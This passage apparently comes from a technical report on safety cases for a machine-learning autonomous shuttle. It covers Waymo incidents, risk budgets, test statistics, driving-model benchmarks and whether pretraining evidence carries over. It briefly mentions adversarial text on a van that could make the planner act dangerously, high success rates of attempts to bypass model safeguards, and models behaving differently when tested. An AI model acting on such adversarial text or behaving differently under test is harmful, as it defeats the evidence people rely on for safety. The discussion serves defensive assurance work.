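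In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it.

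Waymo already knew about stopped school buses, but it had not identified the interaction between an old feature and a new prediction method. No number of miles driven before August 2025 could have revealed this interaction, because it did not exist yet. Anyone who added those miles to the later ones and applied the rule of three would have calculated a bound that did not apply to the version then on the road.

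A hazard analysis could have identified the behaviour in advance, if not its cause. "Stops but moves off again too soon" is one of the unsafe control actions that system-theoretic process analysis yields for the shuttle at a police officer's signal. The same behaviour has since contributed to another recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, partly because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Developers who find one cause of a hazardous behaviour should therefore test the behaviour again with different causes before they move it to area 1.

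#### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. At its peak it affected 130,000 customers, and Waymo cars stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

A dark traffic light was a known scenario. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them during the power cut that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person that it is safe to go, and so many cars did this at once that a backlog formed and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.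 Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the mobile phone network also failed in places, which can cut off a car from the people who are supposed to help it.

The same thing could happen to the shuttles. Suppose one remote operator looks after all 20 and needs 30 seconds to answer a request. On a normal day, each shuttle asks for help once, and none has to wait. In a power cut, each shuttle reaches a dark junction every two minutes and asks for help each time. The operator then receives 600 requests an hour but can answer only 120. Testing one shuttle at one dark junction would never reveal this problem, however many times the developers repeated the test.

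The rule of three assumes that crossings are independent trials, but a power cut affects every vehicle at once. The 7,000 crossings do not give a failure rate in any case, because Waymo published the number of successes without the number of attempts. The power cut also shows that a stationary vehicle can belong in area 3. A row of stalled shuttles can block a fire engine, and a hazard analysis that treats stopping as safe would have missed this.

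Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over, and announced an update that would give the cars information about regional power cuts. The shuttle's developers can add power cuts to their own list. They should also look for other events that could affect the whole fleet at once, such as a wrong map update, a sudden hailstorm or a football crowd leaving a stadium.

### Dividing the risk target among scenario classes

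A single target for the whole vehicle takes too long to prove by driving. Betschinske and colleagues describe how developers can replace it with a smaller target for each hazardous behaviour and test these targets sooner.

The calculation reverses the injury-rate formula that Werling and colleagues applied to the BMW. Developers divide the acceptable rate of harm by how often the situation arises and by the probability that dangerous behaviour in it leads to harm. The result is the largest share of encounters in which the vehicle may behave dangerously. The shuttle's developers can apply this to whole classes of scenario by using the method of de Gelder and colleagues, who estimate how often a vehicle meets each class, simulate its response and add up the expected harm.

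Suppose the developers accept 100 serious injuries per billion hours. How they arrived at this figure is a separate question. They might divide it as follows, with invented numbers throughout:

| Scenario class | Injuries allowed per billion hours | Encounters | Serious injury if the shuttle fails | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing ahead | 50 | 10 per hour | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 million encounters |
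| Cyclist beside a turning shuttle | 30 | 2 per hour | 1 in 20 | 1 in 3.3 million encounters |
| Person directing traffic | 10 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Everything not listed | 10 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

To prove by ordinary driving that officers' signals lead to no more than 10 injuries per billion hours, the fleet would need to drive 300 million hours without such an injury. In the third row of the table, this limit is converted to a maximum failure rate of one in 1,000 encounters, which 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would demonstrate. Developers can stage these on a closed track and in simulation, as long as the staged officers vary as much as real ones do.

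The method still requires difficult estimates for the other columns. If officers appear ten times as often as the developers assumed, the shuttle can fail in at most one of every 10,000 encounters to meet its target. Each estimate also needs its own confidence level, and the uncertainties add up. If the developers have 97.5% confidence in each of the encounter and failure rates, they can claim only 95% for the combination. Classes can also overlap, for instance when an officer waves the shuttle into a turn beside a cyclist.

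The last row is the hardest to fill in, but the Good-Turing estimate gives the developers a starting point. If the shuttle meets a new kind of surprise every 1,670 hours, it meets about 600,000 of them in a billion hours. To stay within 10 injuries, it may seriously injure someone in no more than one in 60,000 of these encounters. If the 2,000 surprises in the first year fell into 300 kinds, and the shuttle hurt nobody the first time it met each kind, the rule of three shows only that it injures someone in fewer than one in 100 such encounters, which is 600 times the allowed rate.

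More driving cannot close a gap of that size. The developers need reasons to expect a mild outcome even when the shuttle does not recognise the situation, for example because it slows down early whenever its sensor readings conflict. They could also assign more of the total to unlisted scenarios, but they would then have to prove lower failure rates for pedestrians and cyclists. Leaving out the row for unlisted scenarios would imply that the list is complete.

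### Using earlier evidence to reduce the mileage

Popov and colleagues argue that nobody can afford enough test driving before a mass launch, so developers need some basis for confidence before the test begins. Bayesian statistics can express this as a prior, a description of which failure rates seem plausible beforehand. The test results then update the prior.

If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, the operator still needs 275 million miles. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to very low rates and reduces the requirement to about 176 million. The 99-million-mile reduction comes entirely from the choice of prior, not from new evidence about the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian methods does not in itself justify less driving, and they recommend the neutral prior until the field agrees on a better approach.

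Real evidence can justify requiring fewer miles. Suppose an earlier version of the driving system covered 100 million miles without a death. If the new version is equivalent in every way that matters, the operator needs only 175 million more. If the developers count each old mile as a quarter of a new one, the operator needs 250 million more. The remaining mileage therefore depends on that fraction, and no standard method exists for setting it. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change in a system can shift its behaviour considerably, as Waymo's new prediction method did.

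Popov and colleagues derive their own prior confidence from a model of how accidents happen. The model divides driving into eight states, based on whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going fast and whether a hazard requires it to brake. Recordings of human drivers show how often each state occurs, and tests of the perception system show how likely it is to overlook a hazard. The model then simulates how often the system overlooks a hazard and an accident results. Developers can check each input with far less driving than they would need to measure the accident rate directly.

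The result holds only for the hazards in the model. Popov and colleagues include only one type of hazard, which requires braking, and count an accident as minor if the car is travelling below 15 metres per second. The shuttle never exceeds 14 metres per second, so all its accidents would count as minor. That threshold comes from collisions between cars, and the developers would have to choose a much lower one for a shuttle among pedestrians.

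Analysts can also use near misses to estimate collision rates with less driving. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the closest encounters in the data, such as the smallest gaps between the shuttle and a cyclist, and extends the curve to a gap of zero. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies in which this method predicted collision rates that matched traffic statistics, with much less driving than the rule of three requires. The prediction depends heavily on how the analyst measures closeness. It also assumes that collisions are near misses that went slightly further, but a shuttle that does not detect a mirrored van at all may hit it without any earlier near misses.

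### Whether broad pretraining shrinks the unknown area

If the shuttle gives way to a horse because its teacher model was trained on thousands of pictures of horses, pretraining has made the city safer in a scenario that nobody had listed.

The horse scenario has moved from area 3 to area 4, so it is now safe but still unknown to the developers. Pretraining can therefore reduce the number of unknown unsafe scenarios without reducing the total number of unknown scenarios. Developers can claim this improvement in the safety case only after someone has measured it.

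Pretraining can also make safe scenarios unsafe. The slogan on the van is harmless to a narrow pedestrian detector, but if a pretrained model responds to it, the scenario moves from area 4 to area 3. Whether pretraining helps on balance depends on how many scenarios move in each direction, how common they are and how much harm they cause.

The shuttle's developers could measure this with two planners that differ only in their pretraining. They would freeze both, collect surprising events from the following months and replay them to each planner in simulation. Suppose the planner without pretraining fails in 40 of 300 events and the pretrained one fails in 15, including 5 that the other handled well. If the planner without pretraining was driving when the developers collected the events, the comparison is biased in favor of the pretrained one, because they selected situations that were difficult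 for the other planner in particular. To find the failures that pretraining adds, they also have to replay a large random sample of driving in which nothing surprising happened.

The developers should also count how many kinds of failure each planner has. For example, if the planner without pretraining fails 50 times over a year of such replays, and only two kinds of failure occur just once, the Good-Turing estimate gives a 4% chance that its next failure will be of a new kind. If the pretrained planner fails only 20 times, but 14 of those failures are each the only one of their kind, the chance is 70%. The pretrained planner drives better, but in another year at the same rates it would produce about 14 failures of new kinds, compared with two for the planner without pretraining. The developers could eliminate nearly all of that planner's failures by fixing the few kinds that recur. Fixing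 the pretrained planner's failures would help less, because most of them would never have happened again anyway, and most of the next year's would be of new kinds.

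## Testing the model against safety requirements

Engineers can't test a model against a hazard such as "drives on when it has to stop" until they specify how often, from what distance and in which conditions the model must respond correctly. Hawkins shows how to specify this for stop signs in the road-sign example he wrote for BSI, the British standards body.

### From a missed stop sign to a measurable requirement

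A safety analysis of the whole vehicle first determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the expected number of stop signs over that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any single sign. For instance, if the analysis allowed one miss per 1,000 miles and the vehicle passed 500 signs over that distance, the acceptable probability would be 1 in 500.

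The camera records each sign many times as the car approaches, so the detector doesn't have to succeed in every frame. Engineers decide how many detections the driving software needs before it acts. They also calculate, from the top speed and the worst-case braking, how far from the sign it needs them. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The detector finds a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
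- Where there is no stop sign, the detector reports none in more than 99% of frames.
- The detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The requirements limit false detections because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. A sign's position matters because a sign beside a motorway exit may apply only to vehicles that are leaving. Hawkins words the false-detection limit ambiguously: the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this forbids only a detector that is wrong almost every time. The sensible reading is that at most 1% of frames may produce a false detection. Even then, a detector that processes ten frames a second could report a phantom sign every ten seconds, so the driving software has to ignore isolated detections.

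Developers then need a measure they can calculate from images. Hawkins uses mean average precision and sets the minimum at 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The developers have to justify the minimum, for example by showing that a box that fits badly enough to fail corresponds to an error of more than 1.2 metres on the road. Well-fitting boxes can make up for missed signs in the combined score, so it is safer to report the three measurements separately as well.

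The detector must reach 0.90 across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Each factor has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins asks for data on every viable one.

### The AMLAS process

The example follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages, which run alongside development. For the stop signs, they work roughly as follows:

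1. Scoping: the developers establish what the detector does in the vehicle, where the vehicle drives and which safety requirements the detector has to meet.
2. Requirements: they translate these into terms that suit machine learning, such as the score of 0.90, and justify the translation.
3. Data: they specify what the data must contain and check that it does. Hawkins's team had about 52,000 images from German roads for a car that would drive in Britain, so they removed signs that Britain does not use. They also had too few images of heavy rain and generated more.
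4. Learning: they train many candidate models, record their decisions and choose the model with the best balance between missed and false signs.
5. Verification: people who did not work on the model assemble a separate dataset, with extra images of extreme conditions. The chosen detector kept its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale.
6. Deployment: the developers check that the detector still meets the vehicle's safety requirements once they have installed it.

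Each stage has a GSN argument template. The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a machine-learning component in a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The original *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) tells developers to expect to repeat stages. If the detector fails in fog during verification, for instance, they may have to collect more images taken in fog or ask the vehicle engineers to exclude thick fog from the ODD.

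AMLAS lets a reviewer trace a test result back to the hazard that made the test necessary. But Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components, such as image classifiers, not generative models such as large language models. The shuttle's developers will have the most trouble with the data stage, because they can inspect the recordings they used for distillation but not everything the large teacher model learned from.

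### Why 95% of frames can mean 95% of signs

The requirement to find the sign in 95% of frames contains a trap. Suppose the camera takes ten frames of each sign, and the car drives past the sign only if the detector misses it in all ten. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

A fleet that passed a million stop signs a day would miss one about every 28,000 years.

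But consecutive frames show almost the same picture. If ivy covers half the sign, a detector that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. In the worst case, the detector finds 95% of signs in every frame and the other 5% in none. It still meets the requirement, with the same test score as a detector whose misses are independent from frame to frame, but the same fleet would drive past 50,000 stop signs a day without detecting them.

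The developers can count signs instead of frames, because frames of the same sign are not independent. A test with 300 signs and ten frames of each contains 3,000 frames, but it may provide little more than 300 independent observations. If the detector finds every sign in time, the rule of three supports a claim that it misses fewer than one in 100 signs. Treating the frames as independent would lower that limit to one in 1,000. Filming the same signs for longer adds little independent evidence, so the developers need more signs. They should also write the requirement per sign.

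### A requirement for the shuttle's planner

The shuttle's planner produces trajectories, so its requirements have to describe acceptable paths. For a police officer's stop signal, the developers have already allowed one failure in 1,000 encounters. The shuttle needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h and travels another 7 metres if the system takes half a second to react. With a small margin, the requirement might be:

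*If an officer who is visible from at least 45 metres away signals the shuttle to stop, the planner proposes a stop before the junction, early enough to brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters.*

A matching requirement would limit unnecessary stops, because a planner that stopped at every junction would satisfy this one perfectly.

Driving models are usually scored by their average distance from the path a human driver took, but this score can't show whether a model meets either requirement. A shuttle that stops 2 metres short of where the human stopped has about the same error as one that stops 2 metres past it, but the second may be on the crossing. Developers therefore have to write a program that scores each trajectory by its consequences.

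### Grading open-ended answers

Testing is harder when a model answers in words, because a good answer can take many forms. In *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,043 questions about 824 street images. Many of the questions contain a trap, such as an instruction to follow a white car when there is none. The researchers had a language model grade most answers as safe, weakly safe or unsafe, and its grades agreed with those of human experts 99.74% of the time.

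The open models tested, which are now old, did poorly. The grader is accurate enough to rank models but not to prove a failure rate of one in 1,000, because its grades differ from the experts' about 2.6 times in 1,000. If its mistakes include passing unsafe answers, they could hide more failures than the requirement allows.

Simpler grading can count badly formatted answers as wrong. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models 7,285 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about what influences a car's behaviour. It searched the responses for the right word or letter and marked unreadable answers as wrong. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, an older model in the same family as Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 36.9%, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Badly formatted answers may partly explain the low score.

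The shuttle does not have these problems because its planner writes no text, but they arise if the developers use a language model as an adviser or to label training recordings.

### Prompts and varying answers

A model's score also depends on the prompt. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, tested whether VLMs can judge speed from video. Qwen3-VL, an open general-purpose model, scored 40.9 out of 100 at sorting its own car's speed into three classes, where guessing would score 33.3. Including the correct speed in the prompt raised the score to 82.0. When the prompt gave a false speed, the models' scores fell sharply because the models tended to rely on that number over the video.

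The shuttle's planner could make the same mistake without any written prompt. The planner receives data on the shuttle's motion over the last two seconds. If a faulty wheel sensor indicates 20 km/h when the shuttle is travelling at 50 km/h, the planner may brake too late, even though the camera images show it moving faster. The developers can test this by replaying recordings with false speeds.

Winter and colleagues also found that changing the order of the video frames made little difference to most results. A planner that ignores frame order cannot tell a child running into the road from one running out of it, so the shuttle's developers should also replay scenes with shuffled frames. If the trajectories hardly change, the planner is not using frame order as it should.

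Some models can give different answers to the same input because their output is partly random. Developers can make a test repeatable by fixing the randomness, as Winter and colleagues largely did, but the result then describes only one of the answers the model might give. If the shuttle's model runs with randomness, the developers have to test each scene many times and count how often the model fails. Even a model with no randomness can react differently to two nearly identical images, and the shuttle never receives exactly the same image twice.

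### Test data in the training set

A test is misleading if the model has already seen the answers. Many studies of driving models use nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. Winter and colleagues note that Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on data derived from nuScenes. They cannot rule out the same for the other models they tested, whose developers disclose only part of their training data.

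Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is. A poor score on a public test is therefore still informative, but a good one may only mean that the model memorized the Boston scenes. The shuttle's developers can avoid this problem by recording new scenes on their own routes after the teacher model's training has ended. They also have to keep these recordings out of distillation, because training the student on the teacher's answers for these scenes would contaminate the test.

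They can also measure the effect by comparing the planner's scores on public scenes with its scores on new private scenes of similar difficulty. If the public scores are much higher, they should discount all of them.

### Results from images and simulation

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that a vision-language model should pass before being built into a car. The researchers selected 1,000 daytime nuScenes images from Boston and asked three models to list the road users and traffic lights in each. Two people had labelled the same images by hand.

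| Model | Images with a perfect list | Objects overlooked | Objects invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 2,862 | 1,418 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 2,123 | 154 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 1,591 | 252 |

All three models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. The test is also strict, since a list that includes eleven of twelve parked cars fails, just like one that omits a pedestrian. More usefully, the test showed that every model missed more objects than it invented, and for a planner a missed pedestrian is usually worse than an invented one. GPT-4.5-preview produced the most perfect lists but invented more objects than GPT-4o, so the ranking depends on which error matters more.

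Still images cannot show what a car does next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, and its decisions affect the situations it then faces. In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) built 100 such scenarios in the CARLA simulator: 75 with roadworks, 10 with pedestrians who step into the road and 15 with people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. They tested SimLingo, the research VLA for which Yu and colleagues wrote their safety case, and LEAD, an end-to-end model without a language component.

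SimLingo had scored 85.07 out of 100 and LEAD 94.70 on Bench2Drive, an established test in the same simulator. On the new scenarios, they scored only 41.00 and 39.95 by the same method. Sahu and colleagues also calculated a stricter "safe driving" score, with extra penalties for hitting roadworks equipment, drifting out of the lane or failing to brake before a collision. They multiplied the result by a measure of how smoothly the car drove. On this stricter score, SimLingo got 15.27 and LEAD 11.85.

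Smoothness accounts for much of the two combined scores, so they don't measure safety alone. Before the final adjustment for smoothness, the scores were 37.58 and 36.88. SimLingo finished ahead of LEAD because it drove more smoothly, even though it crashed on 45 of the 100 routes and LEAD crashed on 43. A safety case should therefore cite the collisions and leave out the combined score.

In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. SimLingo hit the child at 35.9 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child became visible. Even hard braking would take more than a second to stop the car from that speed, so SimLingo was approaching too fast to stop in time. LEAD had 1.2 seconds to react, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. A developer who knew only that both models crashed would not know that SimLingo needs to slow down earlier and LEAD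 needs to keep braking.

The study shows that a model can score well on a benchmark and still do poorly on ordinary hazards that the benchmark underrepresents. Its failure rates are less certain. SimLingo crashed on 5 of the 10 routes where pedestrians stepped out, which is compatible with a true crash rate between about 19% and 81%.

### Limits for each driving situation

An average over all situations can hide poor results in the situation that matters most. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who found six bands of severity in their tests of Alpamayo R1, also measured how much image noise the model tolerates in different manoeuvres. They added random noise to the pixels at four strengths, from 10 to 70. For each manoeuvre, they recorded the highest strength at which the average trajectory error stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. They also calculated how many failures were severe when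 the noise changed the model's written explanation.

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Noise limit | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the lane | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |
| Responding to a stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |
| Moving slightly right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 13.6% |

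The noise limit for all the clips together was 50. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit is too strict for some manoeuvres and too loose for others, and that each manoeuvre needs its own noise limit and a severity figure. For example, the model seldom gets traffic lights wrong, because they remain recognisable in a noisy image, but when it does, it may drive instead of stopping.

The higher limits are uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the clips, only 56% of the samples supported the limit of 70 for stop signals. The 15% allowance also permits more added error in manoeuvres that the model already performs badly. Its average error on clean images was 2.47 metres at stop signals and 1.31 metres in lane keeping, so the allowance is 37 centimetres at stop signals but 20 centimetres in lane keeping. The shuttle's developers should set a fixed allowance for each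 manoeuvre, based on how much room the shuttle has.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, offer a way to estimate performance by situation when some situations are rare. They divide the ODD into combinations such as "rainy, night" and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. Their estimate of the success rate is

(successes + 1) ÷ (observations + 2)

if they assume beforehand that success and failure are equally likely. The added numbers hardly matter after thousands of observations, but they keep an estimate from becoming extreme after only a few. Each estimate also comes with an uncertainty of 2 ÷ (observations + 2).

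They applied this to a conventional detector and a public set of road images. Overall, the detector found 65.3% of the people in the images, many of whom were probably far away and appeared small. On clear days it found 65.0%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22 people, which gives an estimate of 25%. The uncertainty of that estimate is 0.083, more than 100 times the uncertainty for clear days. The poor result in fog barely affects the overall figure because those 22 people are a tiny share of the 24,650 in the average.

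If the success rate is low and the uncertainty is small, the developers have to improve the model or narrow the ODD. If the uncertainty is high, they need more data first. Fog is outside the shuttle's ODD, but rain at night is inside it, and the detector found 58% of 375 people in those conditions.

The method has three weak points. If the software that identifies the situation mistakes clear days for foggy ones, successes in clear weather inflate the estimated performance in fog. Herd and colleagues also count each person as an independent trial, although the model may miss several people in one dark image for the same reason. And the method can only separate situations that somebody has named, so it would count low sun on wet asphalt as "clear, daytime" or "rainy, daytime".

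### The model's written reasoning

Some driving models explain their actions in words. A developer can cite such an explanation as evidence that the model understood the scene only if the explanation is connected to the model's trajectory. For example, a model might write "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing" and then slow down for an unrelated reason.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's reasoning affects its planned trajectory in four vision-language-action models (VLAs). They left the images unchanged, altered the model's reasoning (from "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example) and measured how far the trajectory moved. They then subtracted the effect of rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning, and compared the remaining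 effect with that of blanking the cameras.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to changes in the text's meaning, but even its largest response was only 19% of the response to blank cameras. In another model, AutoVLA, on one of two datasets, reversing the decision in the text moved the trajectory 8% as far as blanking the cameras did, and deleting the text moved it 19% as far. AutoVLA apparently depends more on having some text than on the text's meaning.

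The researchers also checked whether each model's trajectory matched the direction given in its explanation. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on that dataset, Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121. The Alpamayo results are no better than chance, but they may be somewhat unfair because Manalu and colleagues looked only at which side the trajectory ended on. If a car moves right around a parked truck and then follows a bend to the left, it ends up on the left and counts as a mismatch, even though its explanation was correct.

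AutoVLA's high score does not prove that its reasoning is sound either. Its written explanation usually agrees with its path, but changing the explanation hardly changes the path. Both probably follow from the same images and route instruction, in which case the explanation does not cause the path. Such an explanation can be right in 187 scenes and wrong in the unusual one that the safety case is about.

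Chembu and colleagues found even less connection. In one scene, they gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons for its behaviour, and its trajectory did not change. This is weaker evidence than that of Manalu and colleagues, who tested the same model on hundreds of scenes and found that it did respond. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's accuracy on causal questions and the size of its trajectory errors, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5.

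Developers should therefore not use written reasoning to support a claim that a trajectory is safe unless they have shown, for that version of the model, that the trajectory follows the reasoning. The reasoning can still help them find problems. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that when image noise changed Alpamayo R1's explanation, the trajectory moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the explanation stayed the same. The amount of text that changed made no difference to how far the trajectory moved. A changed explanation is therefore a good reason to re-examine a scene, even if the explanation is wrong.

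For the shuttle, only the teacher model writes explanations. These describe the teacher's trajectory, but the student may choose a different one.

### What a passed test supports

If the planner stops correctly in all 3,000 staged encounters with police officers, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that it meets its limit, but only for encounters like those staged. The claim covers the quantised student on the vehicle's own computer only if they tested it there, because the teacher and any unquantised copy are different models.

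Getting representative encounters is harder than calculating the limit. If the 3,000 encounters involve only 30 officers, each filmed 100 times, the developers have learned little about how the planner reacts to a new officer. If 2,700 encounters took place in a simulator that renders hands more clearly than a camera captures them, only the 300 on the test track count, and those support a limit of one in 100. The developers can check the simulator by staging the same encounters there and on the track, then comparing the trajectories.

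Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A planner with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the developers try 20 such planners and keep one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming their errors are unrelated. The developers should choose a planner using one set of scenes, then test it once on a separate set they haven't looked at. If it fails and they retrain it on the failures, they need new scenes for the next test.

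A safety case also contains many such claims. If the developers want 95% confidence that 20 of them are all true, they need, on a cautious calculation, 99.75% confidence in each. This raises the number of encounters needed per claim from 3,000 to about 6,000.

Besides evidence that the model meets its requirements, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for something harder to provide, which Hawkins lists as "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". For the slogan on the van, the developers could show the planner 300 different slogans at red lights and compare each trajectory with the one for a blank van. If no slogan makes a dangerous difference, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 slogans of that kind would. This is reassuring about ordinary advertising, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for a slogan that makes the planner behave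 dangerously, because that person needs only one. To cover that case, the developers need a safeguard that does not read text, such as a separate traffic-light detector that can stop the shuttle whatever the planner proposes.

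## What evidence can be inherited from pretraining

The shuttle's developers need 3,000 staged encounters to support one claim about police officers. The provider of the shuttle's general-purpose model may already have tested the model on millions of images, so citing those results could save a lot of work. Engineers disagree about whether a vehicle's safety case may rely on those results.

### Upstream and downstream safety

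McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two kinds of safety work. Upstream work examines a general model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Its evidence comes from benchmarks, field tests and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. Downstream work examines a finished system in its intended setting and traces how faults there could combine to hurt someone.

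The safeguards a humanoid robot needs depend on where it works. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Testing the robot in a laboratory would not show which safeguard it needs.

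Failure rates in upstream evaluations can also be far higher than a downstream target allows. A downstream target may allow one dangerous failure in a million operations, whereas upstream evaluations have found that tens of percent of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that such models are unacceptable, because the risk depends on what the model is used for.

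### Three positions on inheritance

The strictest position is that a vehicle's safety case must not use any upstream evidence, because safety is a property of a system in its context. Habli and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. A trajectory that passes 40 centimetres from the kerb is harmless on an empty street but dangerous beside a bus queue, so testing the model alone cannot establish whether the trajectory is safe.

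This rules out the conclusion that a model is safe, but not narrower claims about it. A laboratory report on the strength of a brake disc belongs in a car's safety case, even though it does not prove that the car is safe. A claim such as "The model recognises wheelchair users in 98% of daylight street images" could be used in the same way, provided it is still true of the model in the vehicle.

Habli and colleagues take a middle position with their BIG argument, which divides a safety case into modules for ethics, the whole system, purpose-specific models and general-purpose models. Developers often build a purpose-specific model on a general-purpose one, so the argument includes an optional link between those two modules. The shuttle's developers could use this link to connect their argument about the planner to the provider's argument about the general-purpose model.

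The provider's argument would be hard to use for a vehicle because of what it would claim. In the BIG argument, the top claim of the general-purpose module is that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". Habli and colleagues illustrate the evidence for it with a government evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, which covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and resistance to misuse. None of that would help to show that the shuttle gives cyclists enough room. Whether a model behaves differently when someone is testing it is an upstream concern that does matter to a vehicle, because using any test result as evidence assumes that it does not.

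McDermid and colleagues suggest a more practical use for upstream research, which has identified general ways in which models go wrong, such as performing badly on data unlike their training data. Safety engineers could use these as prompts in a hazard analysis, much as they already use prompts like "too much" or "not provided". For a car moving from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether the signs are the same size, since smaller signs are harder to detect from a distance. The developers would still have to answer these questions for their own vehicle.

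The most permissive position is that a vehicle's safety case could inherit evidence if providers supplied it in a suitable form. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from component safety cases for general-purpose models, which they could build into their own arguments. Frontier model developers do not currently provide these component cases.

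A component case would have to name the exact model version, state what the model can do and how often it fails, and list the conditions under which those figures hold to be useful for the shuttle. The shuttle's developers could then check whether their cameras and streets meet those conditions. Car companies already buy processors and operating systems on similar terms, so the existing rules for reusing parts are a good test of the idea.

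### Automotive rules for reusing parts

A chipmaker often does not know which car will contain its processor. ISO 26262 lets it develop the chip as a "safety element out of context", which means assuming a set of safety requirements and designing the chip to meet them. The company that integrates the chip must verify and fulfil every assumption about its use, according to *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of Microchip's safety documentation.

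A general-purpose model does not meet the condition that the supplier develop the element to assumed safety requirements. Its provider made no assumptions about vehicles, so the shuttle's developers have none to verify. The method is hard even for simple parts. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit at every wheel, at the rear wheels only, or in a mixture of positions, and they found that analysing all of these was more complex than analysing one actual design. A company that sells a model only for driving could use this method, because it could at least state the roads and speeds it assumed.

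ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) offers another route, the qualification of existing software components. Qualification requires a specification of the component and evidence that the component meets it and suits its intended use. A pretrained model fails on the specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recognised that some learned functions cannot be fully specified, and recommended separate safety requirements for them instead of a ban. It is sensible for developers to write a specification afterwards and test the model against it, but this produces new evidence and does not inherit any from pretraining.

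Part 8 also accepts a "proven in use" argument, based on a part's record in service. The candidate may come from another vehicle, another safety-related industry or a general catalogue, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an engineering blog from a chipmaker, explains the calculation:

required hours = mean time to failure to be shown × χ² ÷ 2

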